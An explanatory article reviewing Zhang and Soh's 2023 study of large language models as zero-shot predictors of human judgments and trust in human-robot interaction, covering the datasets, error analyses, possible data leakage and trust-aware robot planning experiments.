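# Harold Soh on large language models as human models for human-robot interaction

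## Why use a language model to predict people, and how is it done?

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study and design of robots that work with or near people. Many such robots rely on a human model, the part of the software that predicts a person's actions or mental states. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bowen Zhang and Harold Soh of the National University of Singapore tested whether a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, could serve as a human model. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets no further training for the task and no worked examples in its prompt, the text that describes the scene and asks the question. Zhang and Soh first posted the paper in March 2023 and presented it that year at IROS, a large robotics conference.

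Suppose a home robot is bringing a cup of hot tea to a woman in an armchair. If she will wait for the robot to set the cup on the side table, it should drive straight there. If she doubts the robot and will reach for the cup herself, driving ahead could spill tea on her hand, so the robot should stop and hold the tray still. The robot can't tell which she will do from its cameras alone, because that depends on what she believes about the robot and what she saw it do yesterday. A human model estimates what she will do, and the robot's planner can use that estimate to choose an action.

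### Older ways to build a human model

Designers can write the model by hand. Theory-of-mind models start from assumptions about how people perceive the world, form beliefs and make choices. Bayesian Theory of Mind, for instance, assumes that people act rationally on their beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Because these assumptions are built in, such a model needs little data. But Chen, Fong and Soh (2022) point out in *MIRROR* that people generally do not reason this way. Hand-built models also cope badly with the rich sensor input of real environments.

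Data-driven models assume much less. In behavioural cloning, engineers record people doing a task and train a neural network to copy their choices. A cloned model usually needs a great many recordings before it handles new situations well. Chen and colleagues compared several human models in three simulated tasks where an assistant had to decide what to tell a simulated person. The cloned models predicted that person's actions best on held-out data, but assistants that planned with them helped much less effectively than assistants using the team's own method. Good prediction scores are therefore only partial evidence that a robot can plan with a human model, including a language model.

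In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to work with people without using any human data. They tested their method, Fictitious Co-Play, in a simulated kitchen where two players cook and deliver soup. They first trained 32 agents, each by playing with copies of itself, and saved every agent at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then froze this pool and trained a final agent to work well with all of its members. These partners varied in habits because the agents started from different random seeds, and in skill because they were saved at different stages. In a test with 114 human participants, teams with the final agent delivered more soup than teams with any rival agent, including one trained alongside a model that imitated human players.

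Each agent needed a billion steps of simulated play, which took between three and eight days, and the result was a partner for one game with a known, fixed reward. Zhang and Soh object that a robot in the real world may have no practical way to gather that much interaction. Human data is also still useful. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), a later method called GAMMA did better than Fictitious Co-Play with real players, and its best version used recordings of people. GAMMA's performance also depended heavily on the simulated partners. When it trained on data from one population of agents, it learned no strategies involving tomatoes and generalised poorly to human players.

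In MIRROR, a method developed by Chen and colleagues, the robot first learns the task itself, and a copy of what it has learned becomes the starting model of the person. Engineers then insert small adjustable parts called implants. A perceptual implant might limit how far the simulated person can see, while a policy implant shifts the actions the person is likely to choose. Only the implants learn from human data, so the method needs little of it. In a 21-person study using a driving simulator with dense fog, six rounds of driving per participant provided enough data for an assistant whose warnings reduced collisions compared with both a cloned model and no assistance. The method depends on the person resembling the robot, and Chen and colleagues expect it to fail where the two differ drastically. Zhang and Soh question whether any of these approaches can capture mental states such as emotions.

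### Trust, and what Soh had already found about it

Trust is the mental state that matters most in the 2023 paper, and Soh had studied it for years. He directs the Collaborative Learning and Adaptive Robots (CLeAR) group and wrote his doctorate at Imperial College London on assistive robots, according to his NUS Computing staff profile, *Harold SOH Soon Hong*. In a podcast interview, Discovering Academia's *Harold Soh*, he argued that robots need an "intuitive psychology", which he compared to the intuitive physics by which people know that something will topple if they push it. Because people differ, he would have a robot start from a general idea of how people behave and then learn about each person by interacting with them. A language model could provide that general idea.

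In the same interview, Soh separated trust from trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is a robot's actual ability to act reliably and safely. Trust is a person's willingness to be put at risk by the robot's actions. A person can trust a robot too much or too little. A driver who falls asleep in a car that still needs supervision is over-trusting it, relying on it for a task it cannot do. Too little trust can be just as harmful. *Humans, Robots, and the Trust that binds them* (2020), an NUS Computing profile of Soh's research, gives the example of a US Navy navigator who had little trust in the new technique of radio direction-finding and led seven destroyers aground. Trust calibration means bringing a person's trust into line with the robot's trustworthiness.

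In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) found that people do not have a single level of trust in a given robot, which makes calibration harder. They asked 32 people to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with the statement "I trust that the robot can perform the task successfully" for several tasks. Each person then watched the robot either succeed at two tasks or fail at two, and rated their agreement again. One version of the experiment used a real robot that picked up household objects and moved around a room, and the other used a self-driving car in virtual reality.

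After the household demonstrations, people's trust in the robot for the demonstrated task differed by 0.28 points on average from their trust for a similar task, and by 1.78 points from their trust for a different kind of task. Trust also carried over more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than from easy to hard. Scores on a standard questionnaire about general trust had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94 with the ratings for tasks that resembled what people had just seen, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks that did not. The sample was small and consisted mostly of young people from a university campus, but the main pattern appeared with both robots.

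People judge a robot's appetite for risk as well as its capability. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) had 400 people play an online game with a drone. In each round, the player either let the drone choose where to fly or gave up points to take control. Some drones were more skilled than others, and some took more risks. Players noticed both differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated capability at 0.52 for the skilled drones and 0.29 for the unskilled ones, and appetite for risk at 0.66 for the bold drones and 0.42 for the cautious ones.

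The two judgments also carried over separately to new tasks, although the differences were only a few hundredths of the scale. Both influenced whether players handed over control, and so did the part of their overall trust that neither judgment explained. The effect of intention depended on whether it matched the player's own attitude to risk. Players who liked risk delegated more readily to a drone that seemed to favor it, while cautious players delegated to such a drone less readily. The researchers told half the players that a human was controlling the drone, and these players reported more trust than the rest but did not delegate significantly more often. Asking people how much they trust a robot may therefore not show whether they will delegate to it, and a robot may need to predict either the rating or the decision.

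### From a scene to a set of probabilities

Zhang and Soh state the problem generally enough to cover both. Let *s* be the present state of the scene, *A* the set of agents, human and robot, and *h* the history, meaning every earlier state and what each agent did in it. Let *z* be the one thing the robot must predict about a particular person, such as her next action or her trust in the robot for a given task. An ideal human model would return the true distribution *p*(*z* | *s*, *h*), the probability of each possible value of *z* given the scene and the history. Zhang and Soh approximate this distribution in three steps.

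The first step turns the scene into a text prompt, *x* = *f*(*s*, *h*, *A*), where *f* is whatever procedure produces the prompt. In the paper, *f* is a template that the authors wrote by hand for each task. It holds the instructions that human participants received in the original study, followed by the history, the surroundings and what the robot is about to do. The template has to describe physical facts in words and numbers, so one prompt gives the size of a group of people as a radius of 0.92 metres. The language model gets no information that the template omits, even if the robot's cameras capture it.

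A question with a fixed list of answers follows, either multiple choice or a rating scale. Each answer's label is a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text (a short word, part of a longer one, or a character such as "B" or "5"). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The probabilities of the permitted labels are then used as *p*(*z* | *x*), the model's estimate for the person.

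The single-token labels prevent differences in answer length from affecting the scores. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each at most 1, so longer answers tend to score lower whatever they mean. If every token had a probability of 0.8, a one-token answer would score 0.8 and a five-token answer about 0.33. If a robot compared the probabilities of "intervene" and "stay put and let the robot carry on", the result would partly reflect the length of the phrases. With the labels A and B, both answers are one token long.

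A model can give an answer that isn't on the list. This happened in fewer than 3% of cases, and Zhang and Soh put all such answers into one catch-all class and counted them as errors. They tested Davinci (OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with 175 billion parameters), which they accessed over the internet, and T5 (Google's FLAN-T5-XXL, with 11 billion), an open model that they ran on their own workstation. Zhang and Soh compared the predictions with human answers in three existing datasets, one of them from Soh's study of trust transfer.

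### An invented example

The woman in the armchair can show how this works. Everything in this example is made up, including the numbers. The robot's software fills in a template and sends this prompt:

> A home robot helps a woman in her living room. Yesterday it carried a glass of water to her side table and did not spill any. Today she is sitting in her armchair, and the robot is going to carry a full cup of hot tea to the same table. She rates the statement "I trust that the robot can perform the task successfully" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Her rating is:

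The software then looks up the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "7". It also sends a second, otherwise identical prompt in which the robot spilled the water yesterday.

| Next token | Probability after yesterday's success | Probability after yesterday's spill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
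| Anything else | 0.02 | 0.02 |

After the success, the most likely rating is 5, and the chance of a rating of 4 or more is 0.86. After the spill, with only one sentence of the history changed, the most likely rating is 3 and the chance of a 4 or more drops to 0.30. To predict an action instead, the software would keep the description and replace the rating with a choice between "A. take the cup from the tray" and "B. let the robot put it down".

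The whole distribution is more useful to the robot than the most likely answer alone. Even if B is more likely, a one-in-five chance that she reaches for hot tea may be reason enough to slow down. The spread is harder to interpret, because it could mean that different people in her situation would give different ratings, or that the prompt contains too little about this particular woman, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

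### Reasons for hope and for doubt

Zhang and Soh reasoned that models trained on so much human writing may have learned something about how people behave. Stories, advice columns and arguments, for example, often describe people who lose confidence in someone after a mistake. Other researchers had already begun using language models to replicate classic experiments in psychology and economics. If the idea held up, a robot could have a usable human model on its first day in a home, without anyone having to collect recordings or build a simulator.

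The authors also saw good reasons to expect failure. Work with a robot is physical as well as social, and by early 2023 there was plenty of evidence that language models could make serious mistakes in physical reasoning, even when they wrote fluently. The authors also thought it was still highly debatable whether the models had any real grasp of other minds. In the tea example, a prompt can include the fact that the woman's hand is 40 centimetres from the tray, but the model would still have to work out that she can reach it.

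## How well did the models predict people's judgments and trust?

Zhang and Soh used three datasets, two about robots and one about everyday social life. For each, the baseline was a specialised model trained on data of that kind. They gave the language models no such training, so even matching a baseline would be a good result.

### The three datasets

MANNERS-DB is a dataset of people's ratings of how socially appropriate a household robot's actions are. To build it, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020, *Mind Your Manners!*) used a game engine to generate pictures of a robot in a living room. They varied the number, position and orientation of people, children and animals, and whether music was playing. For each picture, 15 people recruited online rated eight possible robot actions, such as vacuuming or carrying drinks, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). A circle around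 the robot marked its working area in some scenes, and an arrow marked its direction in others. Later projects, including *GRACE* (2024) and *Mind the Context* (2026), use extended versions of the dataset.

The 800 test cases are 100 scenes with eight actions each. The baseline is a Bayesian neural network, which predicts a rating and its uncertainty. It learned 16 kinds of action one after another, as a robot might if its owner kept giving it new jobs.

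Trust-Transfer comes from the experiments in which Soh and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in a robot before and after it succeeded or failed. Its 189 cases are consistent with three tasks for each of the 32 people in the household version and 31 in the driving version. The prompt gives a person's initial ratings and describes the two demonstrations, and the model predicts a rating the person made afterwards. The baseline, GPNN, combines a statistical method that makes similar predictions for similar tasks with a small neural network that adjusts how trust changes.

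For *SocialIQA* (2019), Sap, Rashkin and colleagues paid online workers to write short situations, none involving robots, each with a question and three possible answers. In one, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do next: taste the food, mop up or run around in the mess. Many of the wrong answers are good answers to a different question about the same situation, such as what happened before it, so they are hard to reject on style alone. Zhang and Soh used 1,954 of the questions. Their baseline was BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters that Sap's team had trained on about 33,000 other questions from the set.

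### The overall errors

Zhang and Soh kept each dataset's existing measure of error so that they could compare their results with published ones. For SocialIQA, this is the share of questions answered wrongly. For Trust-Transfer, it is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings. For MANNERS-DB, it is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared distance, which gives large misses more weight. If a model is exactly right on three scenes and two points off on a fourth, its mean absolute error is 0.5 but its root-mean-square error is 1.

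| Dataset | Measure (lower is better) | Davinci | T5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANNERS-DB | Root-mean-square error, ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Trust-Transfer | Mean absolute error, ratings rescaled to 0–1 | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| SocialIQA | Share of wrong answers | 0.278 | 0.181 | 0.340 |

The trust errors look small because Soh and colleagues converted the seven-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Davinci's error of 0.158 means its predictions were off by about one point on the original scale, on average. They don't give the conversion formula, but the error is 0.95 points if a rating of 1 became 0 and a 7 became 1, or 1.1 points if they divided the ratings by 7.

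Davinci therefore matched or beat the baseline on all three datasets, and T5 did so on two. But one baseline was the weakest of three versions of a network built by Tjomsland and colleagues, so beating it is less impressive. In the original tests, its average error was 0.630, compared with 0.480 for a version that learned all the actions together. It did even worse when Zhang and Soh ran it, possibly because they divided the scenes differently between training and testing. The language models' lead over it came entirely from the scenes with circles. In the scenes with arrows, the network had the lowest error, at 0.664, compared with 0.695 for Davinci and 0.762 for T5.

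The comparison on trust is uneven too. GPNN's errors in the two settings are identical to those Soh and colleagues had previously published for tasks the model had not seen in training. Those errors cover ratings made before and after the demonstrations, and GPNN had to estimate a person's starting level of trust. Davinci's prompt included the starting ratings, so it had to predict only the later ones. A difference of 0.001 between the two models would mean little anyway, because GPNN's published standard errors are 0.007 and 0.009.

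### How much people disagree

A robot may also need to predict how much people's reactions will vary. Zhang and Soh could test the models on this only with MANNERS-DB, because the other two datasets have one answer per case. They divided the entropy of each model's predicted distribution by the entropy of the ratings people gave. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if one answer has all the probability, and highest if every answer is equally likely. A ratio of 1 means the two distributions are equally spread out, and a lower ratio means the model's predictions are overconfident.

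Davinci's ratio was 0.467 for scenes with circles and 0.586 for scenes with arrows, so its answers were spread more narrowly than the raters'. The ratio would be 0.47 if raters split evenly between two answers and a model gave one of them a probability of 90%. The paper also gives an overall ratio of 0.645 for Davinci, but this is probably an error, since an average of the two contexts cannot be higher than both. It should be about 0.53.

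T5's predictions were instead too broad, with ratios of 1.354 for circles and 1.226 for arrows. The Bayesian baseline was closest to the raters, at 1.127 and 1.199. Fifteen raters will usually show a little less variety than a large population would, so a ratio slightly above 1 may not be a fault.

Because two distributions can have the same spread and still favour different answers, the paper also reports the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. The baseline again came closest overall, at 0.145, followed by T5 at 0.151 and Davinci at 0.189. Davinci and T5 had almost the same average error on this dataset. But T5 would be the better choice for a robot that has to allow for unusual reactions, because one relying on Davinci would tend to underestimate the chance that somebody minds.

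### Robots in people's personal space

Zhang and Soh also reduced the ratings to a yes-or-no judgment, counting an action as acceptable if most raters gave it at least 3, the neutral rating. Davinci agreed with the majority in 73.3% of cases and T5 in 68.4%, compared with 73.6% for human raters. On this basis, Zhang and Soh describe the language models as reaching human-level consistency on MANNERS-DB, although T5 fell about five points short.

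For each action, the paper gives Davinci's rate of agreement, the share of its approvals that were right, and the share of acceptable cases that it approved. The paper does not give the underlying counts, so the counts below are reconstructed from these rates. They reproduce every published rate and add up to 586 agreements in 800 cases, or 73.3%.

| Action | Cases | Acceptable to most raters | Approved by Davinci | Davinci agrees with majority |
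|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | 100 | 45 | 83 | 56 |
| Mopping | 100 | 44 | 92 | 52 |
| Carrying warm food | 100 | 86 | 80 | 74 |
| Carrying cold food | 100 | 96 | 71 | 67 |
| Carrying drinks | 100 | 96 | 98 | 94 |
| Carrying small objects | 100 | 96 | 100 | 96 |
| Carrying big objects | 100 | 35 | 36 | 71 |
| Picking things up | 44 | 39 | 44 | 39 |
| Starting a conversation | 56 | 44 | 49 | 37 |
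| All | 800 | 581 | 653 | 586 |

In 581 of the 800 cases, most raters found the action acceptable. A program that ignored the scene and always answered "acceptable" would therefore have agreed with the majority 72.6% of the time. Davinci did so in only five more cases, which makes its match with human raters much less impressive. The raters were also giving their own opinions rather than predicting the majority's. The yes-or-no score gives little sign that Davinci could tell a good moment for an action from a bad one, though it is a cruder measure than the errors on the full five-point scale.

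Vacuuming and mopping were the worst cases. Davinci wrongly approved vacuuming in 41 scenes and mopping in 48, and Zhang and Soh examined these 89 failures by hand. Most raters had rejected the two actions in a total of 111 scenes, so Davinci was wrong in about 80% of them. A program that always refused to mop would have agreed with the majority more often than Davinci did.

The researchers looked at the pictures and the raters' comments for the 89 failures. In 56 of them, the robot's action clearly invaded someone's personal space, for example because a person was standing where the robot was about to clean. The researchers then asked Davinci and T5 directly, as a yes-or-no question, whether the robot's working area intruded on anybody's personal space, and both models answered wrongly in all 56 cases.

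They tried again with Davinci, this time prompting it to reason step by step, and it got 15 of the 56 right. In one of the failures, it correctly gave the closest person's distance from the robot as 0.53 metres and the working area as 2.00 metres. It then answered that the robot would not intrude, even though the person was well inside the circle.

Random guessing would have produced about 28 correct answers to the direct question, so a score of zero suggests a fixed tendency to say no. The authors do not report asking the same question about scenes where nobody was in the way, so we can't tell how many of the 15 later successes came from better spatial reasoning rather than a greater tendency to say yes.

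Personal space also explains only some of the errors. Tjomsland and colleagues had found that ratings for carrying big objects and starting a conversation depend on distance as well, and Davinci was fairly weak on both. But its answers also ruled out carrying cold food in 29 of the 96 scenes where most raters had no objection. Zhang and Soh do not explain those errors, and poor judgment of distance is not an obvious cause.

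### The copied trust ratings

T5 did poorly on trust because it usually repeated the person's initial rating, as its outputs showed, whether the robot had succeeded or failed. The original prompt gave the questions about initial trust with the person's answers, described the robot's demonstrations, and then asked about trust again in the same words.

Zhang and Soh suspected that the prompt's layout was the cause. Developers often include example questions and answers in a prompt for the model to imitate. The final question in this prompt was identical to one that already had an answer, so T5 may have treated the earlier answer as an example to copy. Zhang and Soh rewrote the prompt to state the initial ratings as plain facts (for example, that this participant's trust in the robot for this task is 5 out of 7) and to end with an unfinished sentence about the new rating. T5's error fell from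 0.211 to 0.165, while Davinci's barely changed, from 0.158 to 0.159.

T5 had mostly copied the old ratings at first, so its first error is roughly what a program would get by predicting that trust never changes. Davinci's error was about 25% lower than this, and T5's was about 22% lower with the new prompt, so both models got some useful information from the demonstrations. This improvement is better evidence for the method than the tie with GPNN, because it measures what the models added to the ratings they were given.

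This result also shows a risk of using a language model without any human data. The new prompt contained the same facts about the person and the robot, but the change in wording cut T5's error by more than a fifth. Zhang and Soh discovered the problem because they could compare the predictions with real ratings. A developer without ratings could easily have used the first prompt in a robot. Zhang and Soh tested the new prompt on the same 189 cases, so some of the improvement may be specific to this dataset. They also note that they could not try every possible prompt and that others might work better.

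### Comparison with people on SocialIQA

On SocialIQA, Davinci chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and T5 81.9%. Both models beat one of the paper's two human figures, an average of 68.4% taken from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The claim of human-level consistency on this dataset is based on that comparison.

The other figure is 86.9%, which Zhang and Soh label as the best human performance. In the original study, Sap and colleagues gave 900 randomly chosen questions to three new workers and reported the result simply as human performance. They had also discarded questions on which an earlier group of workers could not reach a majority, so the remaining questions should be fairly easy for people to agree on. T5 scored five points below the 86.9% figure and Davinci nearly 15 points below. The claim of human-level performance on SocialIQA holds only against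 the lower of the two human figures.

The people who labelled SocialIQA and MANNERS-DB were not in the situations they judged. Zhang and Soh acknowledge this but assume, based on earlier psychological research, that outsiders can soundly judge what others feel and do. That may be reasonable for Alex and the spilled food, but it is less certain for a robot with a mop, which may bother the person standing next to it more than someone looking at a picture. Of the three datasets, only Trust-Transfer has answers from people who watched the robot themselves.

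### Whether the models had already seen the data

A language model can do well on a test because its training data contained the answers, a problem called data leakage. Zhang and Soh wrote that they could not rule this out because the training data for Davinci and T5 was not readily available. Neither model could have seen the prompts for the two robot datasets, which Zhang and Soh had created, but the raw ratings and the papers about them were public. They considered leakage unlikely for SocialIQA.

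For T5, that was almost certainly wrong. Google made FLAN-T5 by further training an older model on a large set of tasks written as instructions. Longpre, Hou and colleagues published that set in *The Flan Collection* in January 2023, two months before Zhang and Soh first posted their paper. It includes all the datasets in the Public Pool of Prompts, an earlier public collection that researchers had used to train a model called T0. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) lists SocialIQA among T0's training datasets.

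T5 was very probably trained on thousands of SocialIQA questions and their answers. These need not have included the 1,954 test questions, because SocialIQA has a separate training portion, but T5's score of 81.9% is still not a zero-shot result. It is more like the result for BERT-large, a model about 30 times smaller that was also trained on SocialIQA. The training may also explain why T5 beat Davinci, a model 16 times its size, on this dataset but on neither of the others. OpenAI did not publish Davinci's training data, so it is unknown whether Davinci's 72.2% is a true zero-shot score.

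### Models for the task level

Zhang and Soh conclude that language models are better suited to task-level human modelling. A task-level model works with named objects and actions, such as "the robot failed to pick up the lemon", and leaves out geometry and motion. The trust prompts were task-level, and on these the models predicted ratings better than simply repeating the old one. The mopping prompts depended on distances in metres, and on these Davinci did worse than a fixed refusal. Zhang and Soh suggest that a robot may need a separate, lower-level model to handle space and movement. That model could calculate that someone 0.53 metres away is inside a two-metre circle, and the prompt could then describe the person as standing in the area to be mopped, without using distances.

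## Can a robot plan around people's trust with such a model?

Zhang and Soh next connected the language models to a planner, the part of a robot's software that chooses its actions. They tested this on two tasks, clearing a table and passing dirty kitchen utensils. At each turn in both, the person either lets the robot handle an object or picks it up themselves. The prompts could therefore stay at the task level, without requiring the language models to calculate distances.

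### Planning with a predicted person

Zhang and Soh describe each task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical framework for making a series of decisions. At each step *t*, the robot and the person both see the state of the world, *s*ₜ. The robot acts (*u*ᴿₜ), the person responds (*u*ᴴₜ), and the team receives a reward *r*. The state then changes with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the two actions. A policy, *π*, is a rule for choosing actions, and the robot wants the one with the highest expected total reward:

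> best policy = arg max over *π* of E[ Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *u*ᴿₜ, *u*ᴴₜ) ]

Here E is the average over all the ways the interaction could go, and *γ* is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. To compute this average, the planner needs the probability of each response the person might give. The robot doesn't have these probabilities, so Zhang and Soh use the language model's predictions. The predicted variable, *z*, is now the person's response to the robot's action.

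They then solve the MDP with tabular Q-learning. The program keeps a table whose entries *Q*(*s*, *u*) estimate the total reward from taking action *u* in situation *s* and continuing from there. It simulates the task many times with the predicted person. After each step, it moves the entry towards *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *u*′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. After training, the robot takes the action with the highest entry in each situation.

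All of this happens before the robot meets anyone, which is practical because the tasks are small. Table clearing involves five objects, three of them identical bottles, so even a planner that distinguishes every possible history could need a prediction at only 549 points. A longer task would have far more, and Zhang and Soh leave such tasks to future work with more sophisticated planners.

### Clearing a table

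The first task comes from *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), by Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, including Soh. This is a different Chen from the one behind MIRROR. In the task, a robot arm and a person clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can intervene and pick it up or let the robot try.

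| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The robot could handle everything on the table, but people new to it often stopped it from moving the glass. The team's planner treats trust as a number from 1 to 7 that the robot can't see, so the robot keeps a probability for each level and updates them as it watches what the person does. An MDP with a hidden variable like this is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, and the team named its planner the trust-POMDP.

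The planner also needs a model of how trust changes and how it affects behaviour. Chen and colleagues learned both from 76 people who did the task online and reported their trust after each turn. In their model, trust determines *b*, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with an object. The probability that the person stays put is a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of the expected reward. For the glass, the expected reward is 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*), which is zero at *b* = 0.75. Someone who gives the robot a 90% chance will stay put about 86% of the time, compared with about 5% for someone who gives it a 50% chance. For a bottle, the expected reward is never negative, so even a distrustful person will usually let the robot try.

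The best plan is therefore to start with the bottles, build up trust and leave the glass until last. The team compared it with a myopic plan, which ignored trust and started with the most valuable object. The trust-aware plan earned significantly more, with 201 people who watched videos online and with 20 who worked beside a real arm. People intervened on the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person.

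Zhang and Soh replaced the learned model of the person with Davinci or T5 and ran 10,000 simulations using the 2018 team's code. They also tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they had the language model estimate after each turn whether the person's trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and added the answer to the history. In the other, they asked whether the person would trust the robot with the object, instead of what the person would do.

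| Planner | Mean reward (maximum 8) | Chance of intervention on the glass |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-POMDP (2018) | 6.17 | 0.352 |
| Davinci, both changes | 6.17 | 0.352 |
| Davinci, other prompts | 6.13 to 6.15 | 0.357 to 0.366 |
| T5, both changes | 6.10 | 0.368 |
| T5, other prompts | 5.94 to 6.01 | 0.395 to 0.405 |

The best Davinci planner and the 2018 planner match on both measures to the last published digit, so they probably followed the same plan or nearly the same one. The Davinci planner did this without the data from 76 people. The prompt made little difference for Davinci, whose four averages differ by at most 0.04, and the paper gives each an uncertainty of 0.034. It made more difference for T5, which scored 5.95 with the plain prompt.

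The comparison used a simulated person from the 2018 team's code. This simulated person presumably followed the trust model that the 2018 planner used, which would make 6.17 close to the best possible score. If so, Davinci's predictions were good enough to find the right order for five objects when the person behaves as the 2018 model assumes. Zhang and Soh give no score for a plan that ignores trust, so we can't tell whether T5's 5.94 reflects a nearly optimal plan or one little better than ignoring trust.

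### Failing on purpose

The robot never failed in those simulations, so more trust was always better. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), the same team's extended version of the 2018 work, examined what the robot should do if it had a 90% chance of breaking the glass. Trying to handle the glass was then worth −7.8 points on average, so it was better for the person to step in.

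With only its usual actions, the robot went for the glass first, when people were most likely to intervene. The team then also allowed intentional failures, in which the robot deliberately fails at a task it could do, to lower a person's trust. With this option, the robot began with the fish can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person intervened, trust was already low and the robot moved on to the glass. If the person didn't, the robot fumbled all three bottles on purpose before reaching for the glass, so that the person would step in.

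Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that tried to maximize trust. The difference is statistically significant but small. For this test, the researchers had cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3, so fumbling three bottles forfeits 0.9 points and is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attempt on the glass by about 12 percentage points. At the original reward, it would have forfeited 3 points and needed a drop of about 38 percentage points.

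### Passing the utensils

In Zhang and Soh's second experiment, real people saw a robot fail on purpose. A person is washing up, and a robot arm passes them a dirty spatula, egg whisk, pair of scissors and knife. As before, the person can wait for the robot or fetch the object themselves. A good handover, with the clean handle towards the person, scores 1 point. A bad one, where the person can grasp only the dirty end, loses 1 point, and fetching the object scores nothing.

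The robot could always pass the first three objects properly, but it was liable to drop the knife, which lost 10 points and ended the session. Participants didn't know this. The paper says only that the robot "may" drop the knife, but the published averages fit it doing so every time someone let it try. The robot therefore had to earn enough trust to be useful with the other utensils and still have the person take the knife themselves. The utensils were not in the trust-transfer dataset, which made it less likely that Davinci had seen the answers in its training data.

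Zhang and Soh recruited 65 people aged 22 to 54 from their university campus and randomly assigned them to one of two plans. Under the basic plan, the robot always passed the spatula, whisk, scissors and knife in that order and tried to hand over each one properly. The other plan came from the planner with Davinci and both prompt changes. Under this plan, the robot also began with the spatula and whisk, but if the person let it pass both, it deliberately handed over the scissors the wrong way round. For safety, participants made their choices in an online survey and watched a pre-recorded video of each result instead of handling the robot.

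With the basic plan, 21 of 33 people let the robot pass the knife, compared with 9 of 32 with the model-based plan. The mean reward was −4.24 for the basic plan and −1.88 for the model-based one, a barely statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.042). The rewards are noisy because one dropped knife outweighs everything else. Whether people let the robot pass the knife is a clearer measure, and a standard test for comparing two proportions gives a *p*-value of about 0.004 for those counts.

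The planner's reason for failing on the scissors is simple arithmetic. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the person trusts the robot with the knife after a good handover of the scissors, and *p*₂ the chance after a bad one. If the robot always drops the knife, and we ignore discounting, the two choices are worth:

> pass the scissors properly: 1 − 10*p*₁
>
> fail on purpose: −1 − 10*p*₂

Failing loses the robot 2 points, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of trust by more than 0.2. After seeing the robot pass the scissors properly, 14 of 15 people let it pass the knife, compared with 2 of 20 who saw it fail. That is a drop of about 0.83, four times the 0.2 needed. With these rates, the formulas give about −8.3 points for success and −2 for failure.

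This is the best evidence in the paper that Davinci's predictions can guide a robot. Davinci had predicted that one bad handover would make people wary of the knife, and 18 of the 20 people who saw the handover were. The comparison also looks fair, because the two plans were identical until the robot picked up the scissors.

### The handles

Those 35 people were just over half of the participants. The paper's counts also show what the others did.

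| Plan and what happened | People | Let the robot pass the knife |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: saw the scissors passed properly | 15 | 14 |
| Basic: everyone else | 18 | 7 |
| Model-based: saw the deliberate failure | 20 | 2 |
| Model-based: fetched the whisk themselves | 5 | 5 |
| Model-based: everyone else | 7 | 2 |

Apart from the deliberate failure, the model-based plan did no better than the basic one. Under the model-based plan, 7 of the 12 remaining participants let the robot pass the knife, compared with 7 of 18 under the basic plan.

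The model's clearest mistake concerned the five people who let the robot pass the spatula but fetched the whisk themselves. The planner inferred distrust from this, predicted that they would fetch the knife too, and had the robot go for the knife straight away, but all five let it. They explained that the spatula and the knife had similar handles, while the whisk's handle was shorter and looked harder for the robot to grip. The robot's success with the spatula had therefore given them a reason to trust it with the knife.

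The two people who trusted the robot with the knife even after it fumbled the scissors similarly explained that scissors are shaped differently from the other utensils. So the shapes of the objects account for seven of the nine dropped knives under this plan. The five cases with the whisk lost 50 points in total. If those five people had fetched the knife, the plan's average would have been about −0.3 instead of −1.88.

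Soh's earlier work had shown that trust carries over between similar tasks, but a robot also has to know which tasks people will consider similar. Davinci had only a text description, and it treated a whisk and a knife like any other utensils. A designer could add handle lengths to the prompt, but would first have to guess that they mattered, and the model still might not reason well about them. Zhang and Soh conclude that it may be impossible to describe such a task completely in symbols.

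### What the robot was compared with

The basic plan was easy to beat. It ignored trust, did not let the robot fail on purpose, and had it offer the knife after three successes in a row, when trust was likely to be at its highest. The model-based plan differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the language model.

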